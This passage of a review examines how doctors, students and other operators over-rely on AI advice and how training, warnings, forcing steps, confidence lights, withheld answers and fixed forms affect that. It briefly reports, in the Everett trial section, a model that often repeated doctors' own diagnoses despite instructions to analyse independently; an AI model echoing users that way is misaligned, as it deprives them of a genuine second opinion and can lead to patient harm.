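Room to improve does not fully explain the larger gain in the Pakistani trial. In the US trial, GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 points more than physicians without it, and physicians with access gained 2 points, or about an eighth of that gap. In the Pakistani trial, the gap was about 39 points (27.5 + 11.5), and doctors with access gained 27.5, or about 70% of it. But a doctor who copied every answer would have closed the whole gap. The higher share could come from better prompts and better judgement, or from a greater willingness to accept answers to cases the doctors found hard. Either would raise the average score, because the model was usually better than the doctors.

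Access to GPT-4 made little difference in Goh and colleagues' diagnostic cases, but it can help with other types of decision. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial that gave 92 doctors complex cases about tests, treatment and risk. Those with access to GPT-4 did significantly better than those with only conventional resources. On cases about managing patients, epocrates, a medical reference service, reports median scores of 41% for physicians with GPT-4, 34% for those with conventional resources and 89% for a newer model alone. Qazi has said that researchers need to repeat the Pakistani trial with other models, according to CW Pakistan.

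The second Pakistani trial shows that 20 hours of training does not make doctors immune to wrong advice. It cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse, because all its participants were trained. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of a change in how doctors see the advice, has the same limitation, since all 72 of its participants had AI training.

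Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have objected that the result may show only the ordinary effect of wrong information, since a plausible but mistaken opinion may make a doctor less accurate whether it comes from ChatGPT, a textbook or a colleague. Researchers could test this by giving another group of doctors the same mistaken recommendations under the name of a human consultant. An equal loss of accuracy would mean that the doctors had no special weakness for automated advice, while a smaller loss would mean that they were more willing to follow an AI than a person, as "automation bias" implies. Adding a group that received no recommendations would show how much of the difference came from the harm of bad advice and how much from the lack of good advice.

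The right training depends on why doctors follow wrong AI advice. Lessons on how LLMs fail are most useful for doctors who trust machines too much. Doctors who accept any well-written opinion need practice in checking opinions from every source, including senior colleagues.

### Warnings and short lessons

The simplest kind of training is a warning or a page of text. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned final-year high school students either to a control group or to read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong ones 52.1% of the time. The text did not significantly reduce this rate, but students who had read it ignored more of the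 correct recommendations.

Telling people to be sceptical has had similar results. The German research centre TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, in which people classified images with advice from an AI. The researchers made the advice worse over time, so participants could have benefited from becoming suspicious at the right time. Encouraging distrust did not improve performance and tended to make it worse.

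These results make sense if a warning changes how willing people are to accept advice but doesn't help them judge it. Raees and Papangelis define appropriate reliance as the ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice and to act upon that discrimination". A person who reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes" still doesn't know whether the answer on the screen is one of them, so the easiest response is to accept fewer answers, both correct and incorrect.

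Whether that response helps depends on how accurate the tool is. Suppose a warning cuts the share of wrong advice operators accept from 60% to 40%, and raises the share of right advice they reject from 6% to 12%. Suppose also, as in the earlier example, that an operator who rejects a wrong answer always finds the right one.

| Share of the tool's advice that is right | Accuracy before the warning | Accuracy after the warning | Change |
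|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.0% | 74.0% | +7.0 points |
| 85% | 85.9% | 83.8% | −2.1 points |
| 95% | 91.3% | 86.6% | −4.7 points |

In general, a warning raises accuracy only if

(1 − *p*) × (fall in over-reliance) > *p* × (rise in under-reliance),

where *p* is the tool's accuracy. With these figures, the warning helps if the tool is right less than about 77% of the time. Experiments in which the tool is wrong half the time therefore make general suspicion look more useful than it would be with a good product. A course that looks successful in such a test could make a hospital's decisions worse.

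The harm each kind of error causes matters as well as accuracy. If accepting wrong advice can kill a patient and rejecting right advice only leads to an unnecessary blood test, a hospital might reasonably choose the warning even with a tool that is right 95% of the time. To make that choice, it needs to know how often each error happens.

Longer lessons have done better, at least with teenagers. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop. The pupils learned how LLMs generate text and why fluent answers can be wrong. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they used an LLM to solve six science problems, each with a suggested prompt. The pupils did not know that half of these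 prompts left out important information.

The 76 pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, while 40 pupils who did not attend accepted 66.7%. After accepting an incomplete prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also somewhat more accurate in judging the model's answers. Their final scores were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

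The workshop did not obviously make the pupils too suspicious. They accepted 74.4% of the complete prompts, compared with 79.2% in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. When pupils in the comparison group replaced a complete prompt with one of their own, they tended to get worse answers, presumably because they left out something that mattered. Workshop pupils who replaced a complete prompt did not tend to get worse answers.

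However, the workshop may not have taught pupils to tell good prompts from bad. Clerc and colleagues measured this ability with *d′*, which separates it from a general tendency to accept or reject prompts. *d′* is the difference between the acceptance rates for good and bad prompts after each is converted to a position on a normal curve, so a pupil who accepts both equally often scores zero. The average was 0.53 for workshop pupils and 0.28 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues think the workshop may instead have made pupils more likely to act when they noticed a problem.

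The workshop taught pupils to manage the conditions of an answer as well as to check it, and it included practice. Either the lessons on managing conditions or the practice could explain why it worked better than a text. The comparison is weaker than the one in Puppart and Aru's experiment, because timetables determined which classes attended and the researchers had no measure of the pupils' earlier ability in science. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test.

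Training may also be most helpful to people who are already good at the task and need it least. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions*, Chiang and Yin (2022) gave members of the public different tutorials before they made decisions with a model's help. An interactive tutorial about the specific model reduced over-reliance among strong performers, but none of the tutorials changed how much weaker performers relied on the model. This fits the earlier evidence that novices may know a model can fail and still not recognise a failure.

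### Practice with the tool's mistakes

Operators can also learn about failures by experiencing them. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some received wrong diagnoses during training, while others only heard that the aid could fail. Those who had received wrong diagnoses later checked more of the evidence before acting on the aid's advice, but still did not check everything they should have.

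The type of automation failure that operators experience in training matters. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016), in *Experience of Automation Failures in Training*, trained 45 people on a similar simulation. For one group the automation worked perfectly, for another it missed faults, and for the third it detected faults but diagnosed them wrongly. A week later, everyone faced both missed faults and wrong diagnoses. People who had trained with automation that missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. They had practised noticing problems the system missed, which guards against omission errors, but avoiding commission errors takes a different habit, checking the system's output. A radiologist trained only on the tumours a classifier misses may likewise be unprepared for its false marks.

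Hussein Mozannar and colleagues have tried to teach people where a model is weak. In their first experiment, reported in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), online workers were given questions about short passages of text. They could answer themselves or press a button to let an AI answer. The researchers simulated the AI so that it was always right on some of 11 topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on the others.

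One group of 50 workers first studied nine examples, each from a different topic. An algorithm had chosen the examples to be as informative as possible. For each one, the worker answered, found out whether they and the AI were right, saw two related examples and wrote down a rule about when to trust the AI. They could read their rules during the test. A second group of 50 had no lessons but, unlike the first group, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely its words matched those of the correct answer.

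The lessons made no difference overall, with average scores of 58.2 for the taught group and 57.6 for the other group. But taught workers did better on the questions they answered themselves (67.6 compared with 57.6) and worse on those they left to the AI (50.7 compared with 57.8). They had become better at recognising when to rely on themselves, but not when to rely on the AI. Some of the difference on questions left to the AI may be because the other group could see the AI's answers. Because the taught group was delegating, the result may not apply to tools whose output the operator can inspect.

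Only 25 of the 50 taught workers wrote accurate rules, for example that the AI was good at a particular topic. Others wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or irrelevant. Workers with accurate rules scored 62.8, and the rest scored 53.5. This gap does not prove that accurate rules caused the higher score, because the more capable workers may have been better at both writing rules and answering questions. Even workers with accurate rules often failed to follow them.

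In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues told people the rule instead of leaving them to work it out. They first recorded how people performed with and without the AI. An algorithm then looked for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and an LLM described each group in words, for example as clear, uncongested highways at night. During the lessons, people tried a case from each group, learned whether they and the AI were right, and read the description with advice on whether to use the AI. They repeated any lesson in which they answered incorrectly.

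The researchers tested the method on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from a car. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5.

| | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
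| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

On the traffic-light task, people with lessons did significantly better than people who used the AI without them, and their average was higher than that of people or the AI alone. With a simpler version of the lessons that left out the descriptions, accuracy rose to 80.4%, but the increase could be due to chance. The lessons had no effect on the multiple-choice questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons had less to add there because the AI was much better than the people and its explanations often indicated when its answer was uncertain.

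Even the group without lessons had read a card describing the AI, its training data and its accuracy on different kinds of image. The gain on the traffic lights therefore came from adding practice and specific rules to the kind of information sheet many suppliers already provide. The study reports overall accuracy and how often people pressed the button to use the AI's answer, which rose from 16.5% to 25.5% on the traffic lights. But these figures do not show whether people accepted fewer wrong answers, rejected fewer right ones, or both.

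To copy the method, a hospital would need records of its own cases showing what staff decided alone, what the tool advised and what turned out to be right. It would also have to repeat the analysis after each update to the tool, because staff taught the old version's weaknesses could accept the new version's mistakes.

### Practice at gathering evidence

Some training focuses on the operator's own work instead of the tool's weaknesses. In Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, participants studied ship movements with help from a machine-learning aid. The researchers first required them to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid, then let them decide how much evidence to collect and when to use the aid.

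Once participants had the choice, they collected less evidence and used the aid less often than during training, but they still did better than on trials without the aid. Patton and colleagues conclude that briefly practising good habits may be a practical form of training. Part of the improvement may have come from the aid itself, because the comparison was with unaided trials. The early return to old habits is a warning for employers, because it happened during the experiment, without the time pressure of a busy shift.

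In some jobs, the tool never receives the most important evidence. *Training Towards Critical Use* (2023) examined the screening of child maltreatment reports, where an AI predicts risk without using the written account of the family's situation. In a randomised online experiment, novices practised rapidly on cases with no real consequences. Their disagreements with the AI came to resemble those of experienced workers, and they reported using details from the written accounts to decide when the prediction was unreliable.

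This is encouraging because knowing what information the tool lacks is one of the hardest skills to convey on an information sheet. However, novices can resemble experienced workers and still be wrong. The researchers did not simply count errors because often no one can say afterwards what the correct decision about a family would have been. If experienced workers share a prejudice, novices who learn to disagree with the AI in the same kinds of cases could acquire it too.

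Medical schools have started to combine lectures with practice. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students an introductory lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and did not change for the other 94. Students who were least accurate at first improved the most.

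Of the 91 students whose accuracy changed, 26 (29%) became less accurate. Both the students who improved and those who got worse reported being influenced more by the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They apparently knew that it had changed their minds but could not reliably tell whether it had helped. All the students had attended the lecture, so the exercise cannot show whether the lecture made any difference. Hayden and colleagues recommend following such practice with a discussion led by teaching staff, where the 26 students who got worse would at least learn that the AI had misled them.

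### What carries over to other situations

Training is useful at work only if it still helps with cases, failures and conditions that the course did not cover. Pupils in Clerc and colleagues' workshop practised on subjects other than the science problems in the test, so what they learned carried over to new material. But the test came only two days later and used the same kind of tool.

More specific lessons may carry over less well. In the 2021 experiment, Mozannar and colleagues taught nine topics but tested people on 11. When taught workers left a question to the AI, they scored an average of 51.4 on the familiar topics and 43.0 on the two new ones. The untaught group scored about the same on both sets, at 57.8 and 56.7. There were few questions on the new topics, so the drop could be chance, but it would also fit with people applying a rule such as "the AI is good at music" to subjects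 where it doesn't hold.

Working with an AI does not necessarily prepare people to work without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether items were misinformation. They did much better while a chatbot was helping them, but their accuracy when working alone after these conversations declined steadily over the period. The researchers attribute the decline partly to dependence on the chatbot or to tiredness within a session. The chatbot gave people correct answers without teaching them how to find those answers themselves. A trainee who always sees a classifier's marks before reading a scan may similarly miss the practice of reading scans unaided. Bainbridge foresaw this problem for operators of automated plants.

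Training can also make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people of every skill level overestimated how well they had done with ChatGPT, and those with more AI literacy overestimated by more. The study did not train anyone, so it doesn't show that a course causes overconfidence, but it does cast doubt on judging a course by how competent people feel afterwards. Among Clerc and colleagues' pupils, answers to questionnaires about AI and about their own thinking were practically unrelated to scores on the science problems.

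An employer who wants to know whether a course has worked therefore has to watch what people do. The employer could give the same cases to staff who have taken the course and similar staff who have not, with right advice on some cases and wrong advice on others. The test should include at least one type of error that the course didn't cover, and some of the testing should take place months later. If over-reliance falls while under-reliance stays the same, the course has probably improved people's judgement. If over-reliance falls but under-reliance rises, the course may only have made them more suspicious of the tool.

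## Can the tool's design make up for inexperience?

Even after good training, safety depends on what operators remember and how closely they pay attention at the end of a shift. Safety engineers therefore prefer to remove a hazard by design where they can. A factory can put up a sign telling workers to keep their hands out of a press, or fit a guard that stops the press when a hand is inside. The guard also protects a worker who is tired or who started this morning and has not read the sign.

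Wrong advice is harder to guard against by design, because nobody knows in advance which advice is wrong. Designers can remove some causes of wrong advice, such as a missing medication list, and can make a tool withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. Most other design measures only help the operator notice a bad answer, so they still depend on vigilance.

Even so, a well-timed prompt can do more than a general instruction to take care. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, had 96 doctors diagnose ten written cases, see GPT-5.2's advice and revise their diagnosis if the two differed. Doctors who had read that they were fully responsible for the outcome were right 59.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% for a control group. Doctors who saw a reminder about responsibility only when they disagreed with the model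 were right 71.7% of the time. Each group had only 24 doctors, and the results do not separate cases where the model's advice was right from cases where it was wrong. The doctors who saw the reminder changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, so they may have accepted more good advice rather than caught more errors.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A tool can enforce Health Education England's advice by requiring operators to enter their own answer before it shows them its answer. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think.

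In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps with 199 online participants. People looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or press a button to see the advice.

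| Share of people who chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI gave wrong advice about a meal, the forcing steps prevented some of the harm, but people still did much better on those meals with no AI. The three steps did not differ significantly in their effects, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a simple delay.

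The steps also seem to have made people reject more good advice. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so a gain of 19 points on those meals should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points, but it rose by only 1. People with a forcing step must have done about 5 points worse when the AI was right. They also found the system more complex.

Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The steps were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

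In a trial with 70 US doctors, those who answered before consulting the AI did unexpectedly worse on some important decisions than those who saw its analysis first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave the doctors a customised version of GPT-4 and the same cases that Goh and colleagues had used. One group scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. Another group, who saw the AI's analysis before answering, scored 85%. The 3-point difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who answered first scored 8.9 points lower than those who saw the AI's analysis first.

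The likely reason is that doctors who went first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The software instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but the model often repeated that view, so the doctors lost much of the benefit of a second opinion. In a sample of cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not received them.

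Software could avoid this by saving the doctor's answer and sending it to the model only after the model has answered. Everett and colleagues did not test that arrangement. They also did not put deliberate errors into the advice, so the trial cannot show whether deciding first protects doctors from wrong advice, which is the main reason to do it. Among participants who followed the instructions, those who decided first spent an average of 92 seconds longer on each case.

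Forming an opinion first does not stop the advice from influencing operators either. The pathologists tested by Rosbach and colleagues had already judged each image alone, but their final estimates were still 4.4 points higher on average for each extra 10 points in the AI's estimate. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms and then reconsidered them with AI. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

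Having doctors form their own opinion before they look at the AI's output may still reassure patients. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor in a described consultation did this.

### Showing how reliable the advice is

An accuracy cue, unlike a general warning, shows the operator which answers deserve more suspicion. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested such cues in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial posted in June 2026. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 on each. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations.

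The control group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other group also saw its accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to Veeva's registry entry for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the plan was for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 to generate confidence ratings for the recommendation, so one of the three raters was the model whose advice the doctors were reading.

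The average of the three ratings set the colour of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it was above that figure but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's test accuracy were 90% and the models rated a recommendation at 95%, 90% and 70%, the average would be 85% and the light would be red. The usual safety warnings stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

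Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), as marked by graders who did not know which doctors had seen them. The true benefit could be anything from slight to large. In the earlier Pakistani trial, deliberate errors lowered scores by 14.0 points, so a gain of 7.6 would make up about half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the trials used different models and different doctors.

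This is the most direct evidence that a change to the screen can protect doctors who have already had training. But the 7.6-point gain is an average over right and wrong recommendations, so it is unclear how much of it came from catching errors. The doctors also saw both cues together, and either one may have produced most of the gain.

The deliberate errors may have made the traffic light seem more effective than it would be in practice. A model that would have diagnosed the case correctly can easily disagree with a recommendation that someone has altered. In a hospital, the errors would be ChatGPT's own, so GPT-5.1 may be confident in them and the other two models may make some of the same ones.

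Doctors could also trust the light too much. Someone who has learned that red means trouble may stop reading carefully when the light is green or orange, just as the students in Skitka's study missed events that their automated aid did not flag. Researchers would need to test incorrect ratings as well as correct ones to find out whether this happens.

| | The light warns the doctor | The light reassures the doctor |
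|---|---|---|
| The advice is wrong | She may catch an error she would have missed | She may miss an error she would have caught |
| The advice is right | She may reject good advice | She may accept good advice more readily |

The test would need cases of all four kinds, and a comparison group that saw the same advice without a light. Suppose a hospital's tool gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The light flags 60 of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 90 of the 900 right ones. If the warnings help doctors catch another quarter of the 60 flagged errors, they prevent 15 mistakes. If the lack of a warning reassures doctors so that they miss another fifth of the 40 unflagged errors, it causes 8 mistakes. If doctors reject a tenth of the 90 good recommendations that the light flagged, they make 9 more. In total, the hospital has two more mistakes than it would have had without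 the light.

If half of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, as in the trial, and the light always showed the right colour, it would prevent 125 mistakes, assuming the same effect on doctors. A successful trial of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a light would help when it is sometimes wrong and the tool is usually right.

A convincing test would show that doctors shown a misleading green light catch about as many errors as doctors shown no light. If they catch fewer, the errors the light helps doctors find would have to outweigh those it makes them miss, at the rates expected in ordinary hospital use. The researchers would also need separate results for inexperienced doctors, who have less knowledge with which to question a green light.

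### Withholding uncertain advice

Withholding advice comes closer to removing the hazard than a warning does, because operators cannot follow a wrong answer that the tool never gives. Suppose a tool is right in 85 of 100 cases, and its supplier makes it withhold its 20 least certain answers, ten of which would have been right. Of the 80 answers it still gives, 75 are right, or about 94%.

The operator has to decide the other 20 cases alone. An expert who gets 80% of them right will make 16 correct decisions, whereas following the tool would have given ten. A novice who gets only 30% right will make six, and would have done better to follow the tool. Withholding advice therefore protects novices only if someone more skilled can take over the case. The screen must also make clear that the tool has not given an answer, or the operator may assume that it found nothing wrong.

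People also respond differently to a tool that sometimes gives no advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave members of the public eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Participants made a choice, saw any advice the AI gave and could then change their minds. Some received advice every time. The others read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two of the middle decisions they saw the message "No advice available." Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's choice. They analysed results from 455 people.

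| How people rated their own financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% ("experts") | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Everyone else | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

The rise among self-described experts differed significantly from the change among everyone else, whose drop could be due to chance. The self-described experts also said that dealing with the advice took about 20% less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld it. They had become less willing to take advice from the AI that always gave it, and occasionally withholding advice seems to have prevented that decline. The accuracy of people's first answers did not predict how they responded to the withholding, so their confidence seems to have mattered more than their ability.

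The AI's advice in the experiment was always correct, so the experiment does not show that silence protects anyone from bad advice. The researchers withheld advice at random to separate people's reactions to silence from any improvement in the advice. A real tool would withhold its weakest answers. Wolczynski and colleagues provide evidence that this might reduce under-reliance among confident people, but over-reliance is the greater danger for novices.

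### Explaining the advice

An explanation is supposed to let operators see how a tool reached its answer and reject the answer if the reasoning is bad. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the explanation was easier than doing the task.

In one experiment in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people had to find the shortest route through a network. A person who sees a suggested route can add up its distances and compare the total with another route's, without having to search from scratch. Full explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than partial ones did, although the researchers had designed the partial ones to make people think. A second experiment was on correcting spelling and grammar. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the explanations.

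Medical explanations are often harder to check than a sum. In the skin-disease study, written explanations made wrong advice more harmful to lay people. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a study in which students who received misleading LLM explanations tended to be confident whether or not they were right. Students who feel sure have little reason to ask a senior colleague for help.

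Explanations may do even less for novices when a decision has no agreed right answer. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot study with 263 civilians without medical training. Participants chose which of two casualties to treat first, then saw what a simulated AI had decided in a similar situation. The AI's explanation was shown on the screen, available behind a button, or absent.

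The study measured trust, not the quality of decisions. Its clearest result is that untrained people trusted the AI more when it made the same choice they did (the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high). Such trust is a poor safeguard when their own choice may be wrong. Trust was lower without an explanation, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10). Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations had the greatest effect on people who already agreed with the AI, but their statistical tests do not support this (*p* = 0.36 and 0.89).

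Smith and colleagues recommend developing explanations that adapt to the user's expertise. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that ordinary explanations don't help with options the machine did not recommend, and proposes building support around the possibilities the user is considering instead of defending a single recommendation. This would suit a doctor who already suspects two diseases, but a novice who has not thought of the right one would also need the tool to suggest possibilities.

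### Fixed forms and locked settings

Design can help a novice most before the tool produces an answer. An LLM's answer depends on everything in the text it receives, so a hospital can have software prepare that text instead of leaving it to an inexperienced nurse. The software could take current medicines and blood results from the patient's record, ask when each symptom began, and put the facts into a question that the hospital has tested. It could also open a new chat for each patient and prevent staff from changing the model's settings. For the 76-year-old man with a slow pulse, the question would then include his diltiazem even if the nurse had never heard of the drug.

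Everett and colleagues found some evidence that preparing the instructions in advance helps. Their doctors gained 7 to 10 points from a version of GPT-4 with a fixed set of instructions, while access to ordinary GPT-4 had made little difference to the doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial. Both trials used the same cases and scoring method, and doctors without AI scored about the same in each. However, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of Everett and colleagues' trial, notes that 32% of Goh and colleagues' participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% of Everett and colleagues' participants. Greater familiarity could explain part of the gain. Everett and colleagues' doctors also pasted in complete written cases, so they did not have to decide which facts mattered.

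The same trial shows the weakness of relying on instructions. The researchers told doctors to start a new chat for each case and demonstrated the procedure, but six of the 70 still did not follow it, for example by continuing an old chat or leaving out their own answers. The model did not follow its instructions reliably either. Besides echoing the doctors, it left out the intended comparison of the two opinions in 10% of cases where the doctor went first. Software that opens the new chat itself, or withholds the doctor's answer from the model, does not depend on instructions for those steps.

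*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* supports the same conclusion. In its simulations, biased statements from patients made six LLMs considerably less accurate. Rewording the prompt or changing the temperature, a setting that controls how much an LLM's answers vary, helped little. Using one model for the conversation and another for the reasoning restored most of the lost accuracy. A supplier could set up such a system for members of the public, who could not be expected to do it themselves.

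Fixed forms have drawbacks. They cover only what their designers thought of, and may leave out an important fact, such as the patient's recent return from abroad. A busy nurse may type anything into a compulsory field to get past it, so the form should accept "not known" and mark the information as missing for the model. It also needs a space for free text, though what users enter there will again depend partly on their experience. If the hospital's record is out of date, the software will send the same wrong medication list every time, however careful the nurse is. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* includes help with phrasing a question among possible design measures. This is less restrictive than a fixed form but leaves the choice of facts to the user.

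### Why one design may not suit everyone

Design features that guard against AI errors may help only the operators who most need them. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" 63.3% of the time without AI and 23.3% of the time with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63.3% of the time in both conditions. Protection from false marks could therefore have helped the inexperienced readers a lot and the very experienced readers not at all, although each figure comes from only 30 readings.

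Experienced readers would still have to spend time on a protective step. If it added 92 seconds to each of 30 cases, it would take up 46 minutes of a shift. People who have to click through the same step all day may also stop thinking about it. *Who Does What?*, an analysis of the roles people give to LLMs, cites work suggesting that forcing steps can worsen automation bias and contribute to "alert fatigue" among doctors.

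Giving novices a more protective version of the tool and experts a faster one requires a way to tell them apart. Job titles and years of practice are easy to look up, but they are poor predictors of how people within a profession rely on the tool. Self-ratings could be worse. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, people who rated their own skill highly were more reluctant to take advice, even when it was right. A hospital that removed safeguards for everyone who felt expert would also remove them for overconfident staff.

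A better measure would be how well the operator does the task without the tool, and with it when some of its advice is wrong. Those results would apply only to that kind of task. For example, a heart specialist covering a general ward at night may be a novice with half the patients. Until a hospital has such results, the protective version is the safer default for everyone, because an expert given that version loses time, while a novice given the fast version may harm a patient.

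Some safeguards can adapt to the case without measuring the user's expertise. Liu and Wu's reminder appeared only when doctor and model disagreed, so it did not interrupt doctors who agreed with the model. But it also did not appear when both had made the same mistake, and a novice who shares her first guess with an LLM makes such agreement more likely. Fixed forms and automatic new chats avoid this problem. They can add very little work for an expert if the software fills in the forms from the record, so a hospital can reasonably use both for all its staff.

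## How can a system be tested for its least experienced user?

A hospital that gives its staff fixed forms and locked settings still has to find out whether these measures protect the least experienced user, the person with the fewest relevant skills among those likely to operate the tool. That person may be a stand-in or alone on a night shift.

A tool's own accuracy does not show how accurate its least experienced users will be. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, every radiologist worked with the same simulated tool, which was correct on 70% of the test images. Across its correct and incorrect suggestions combined, inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time and very experienced ones about 71%.

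An average over all users is also a poor test for the least experienced. If experienced staff make most of the decisions, their gains can hide a loss among a few newcomers, who may make nearly all the decisions overnight.

### Testing people and tool together

Joint testing means measuring the decisions people and a tool make together, both when the tool's advice is good and when it is bad. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, have developed a version of it since 2020. Woods had already called for designers to judge people and machines together in 1985.

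The team published its largest test in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Participants performed well if they rated their concern high for patients heading for an emergency and low for the others.

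All participants could see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the set-up, they also saw an AI prediction of how likely an emergency was, AI annotations pointing out relevant data, both, or neither. The researchers chose cases in which the predictions ranged from very good to badly misleading.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. The percentages are relative to how well participants told emergencies from other patients on their own, so a 100% decline means they could no longer tell them apart. Suppose a student working alone gives emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of three points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points.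 A 120% decline would turn it into −0.6, meaning the student would be slightly more worried about the other patients than about the emergencies.

The algorithm got some cases badly wrong that participants handled easily without it. When participants saw its predictions, they followed it into mistakes they would not otherwise have made. The annotations did not prevent this, even when the annotated data contradicted the prediction. Rayo said that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overrode everything else. A tester who looked at the people and the algorithm separately might instead have expected the people to compensate for the algorithm's weaknesses.

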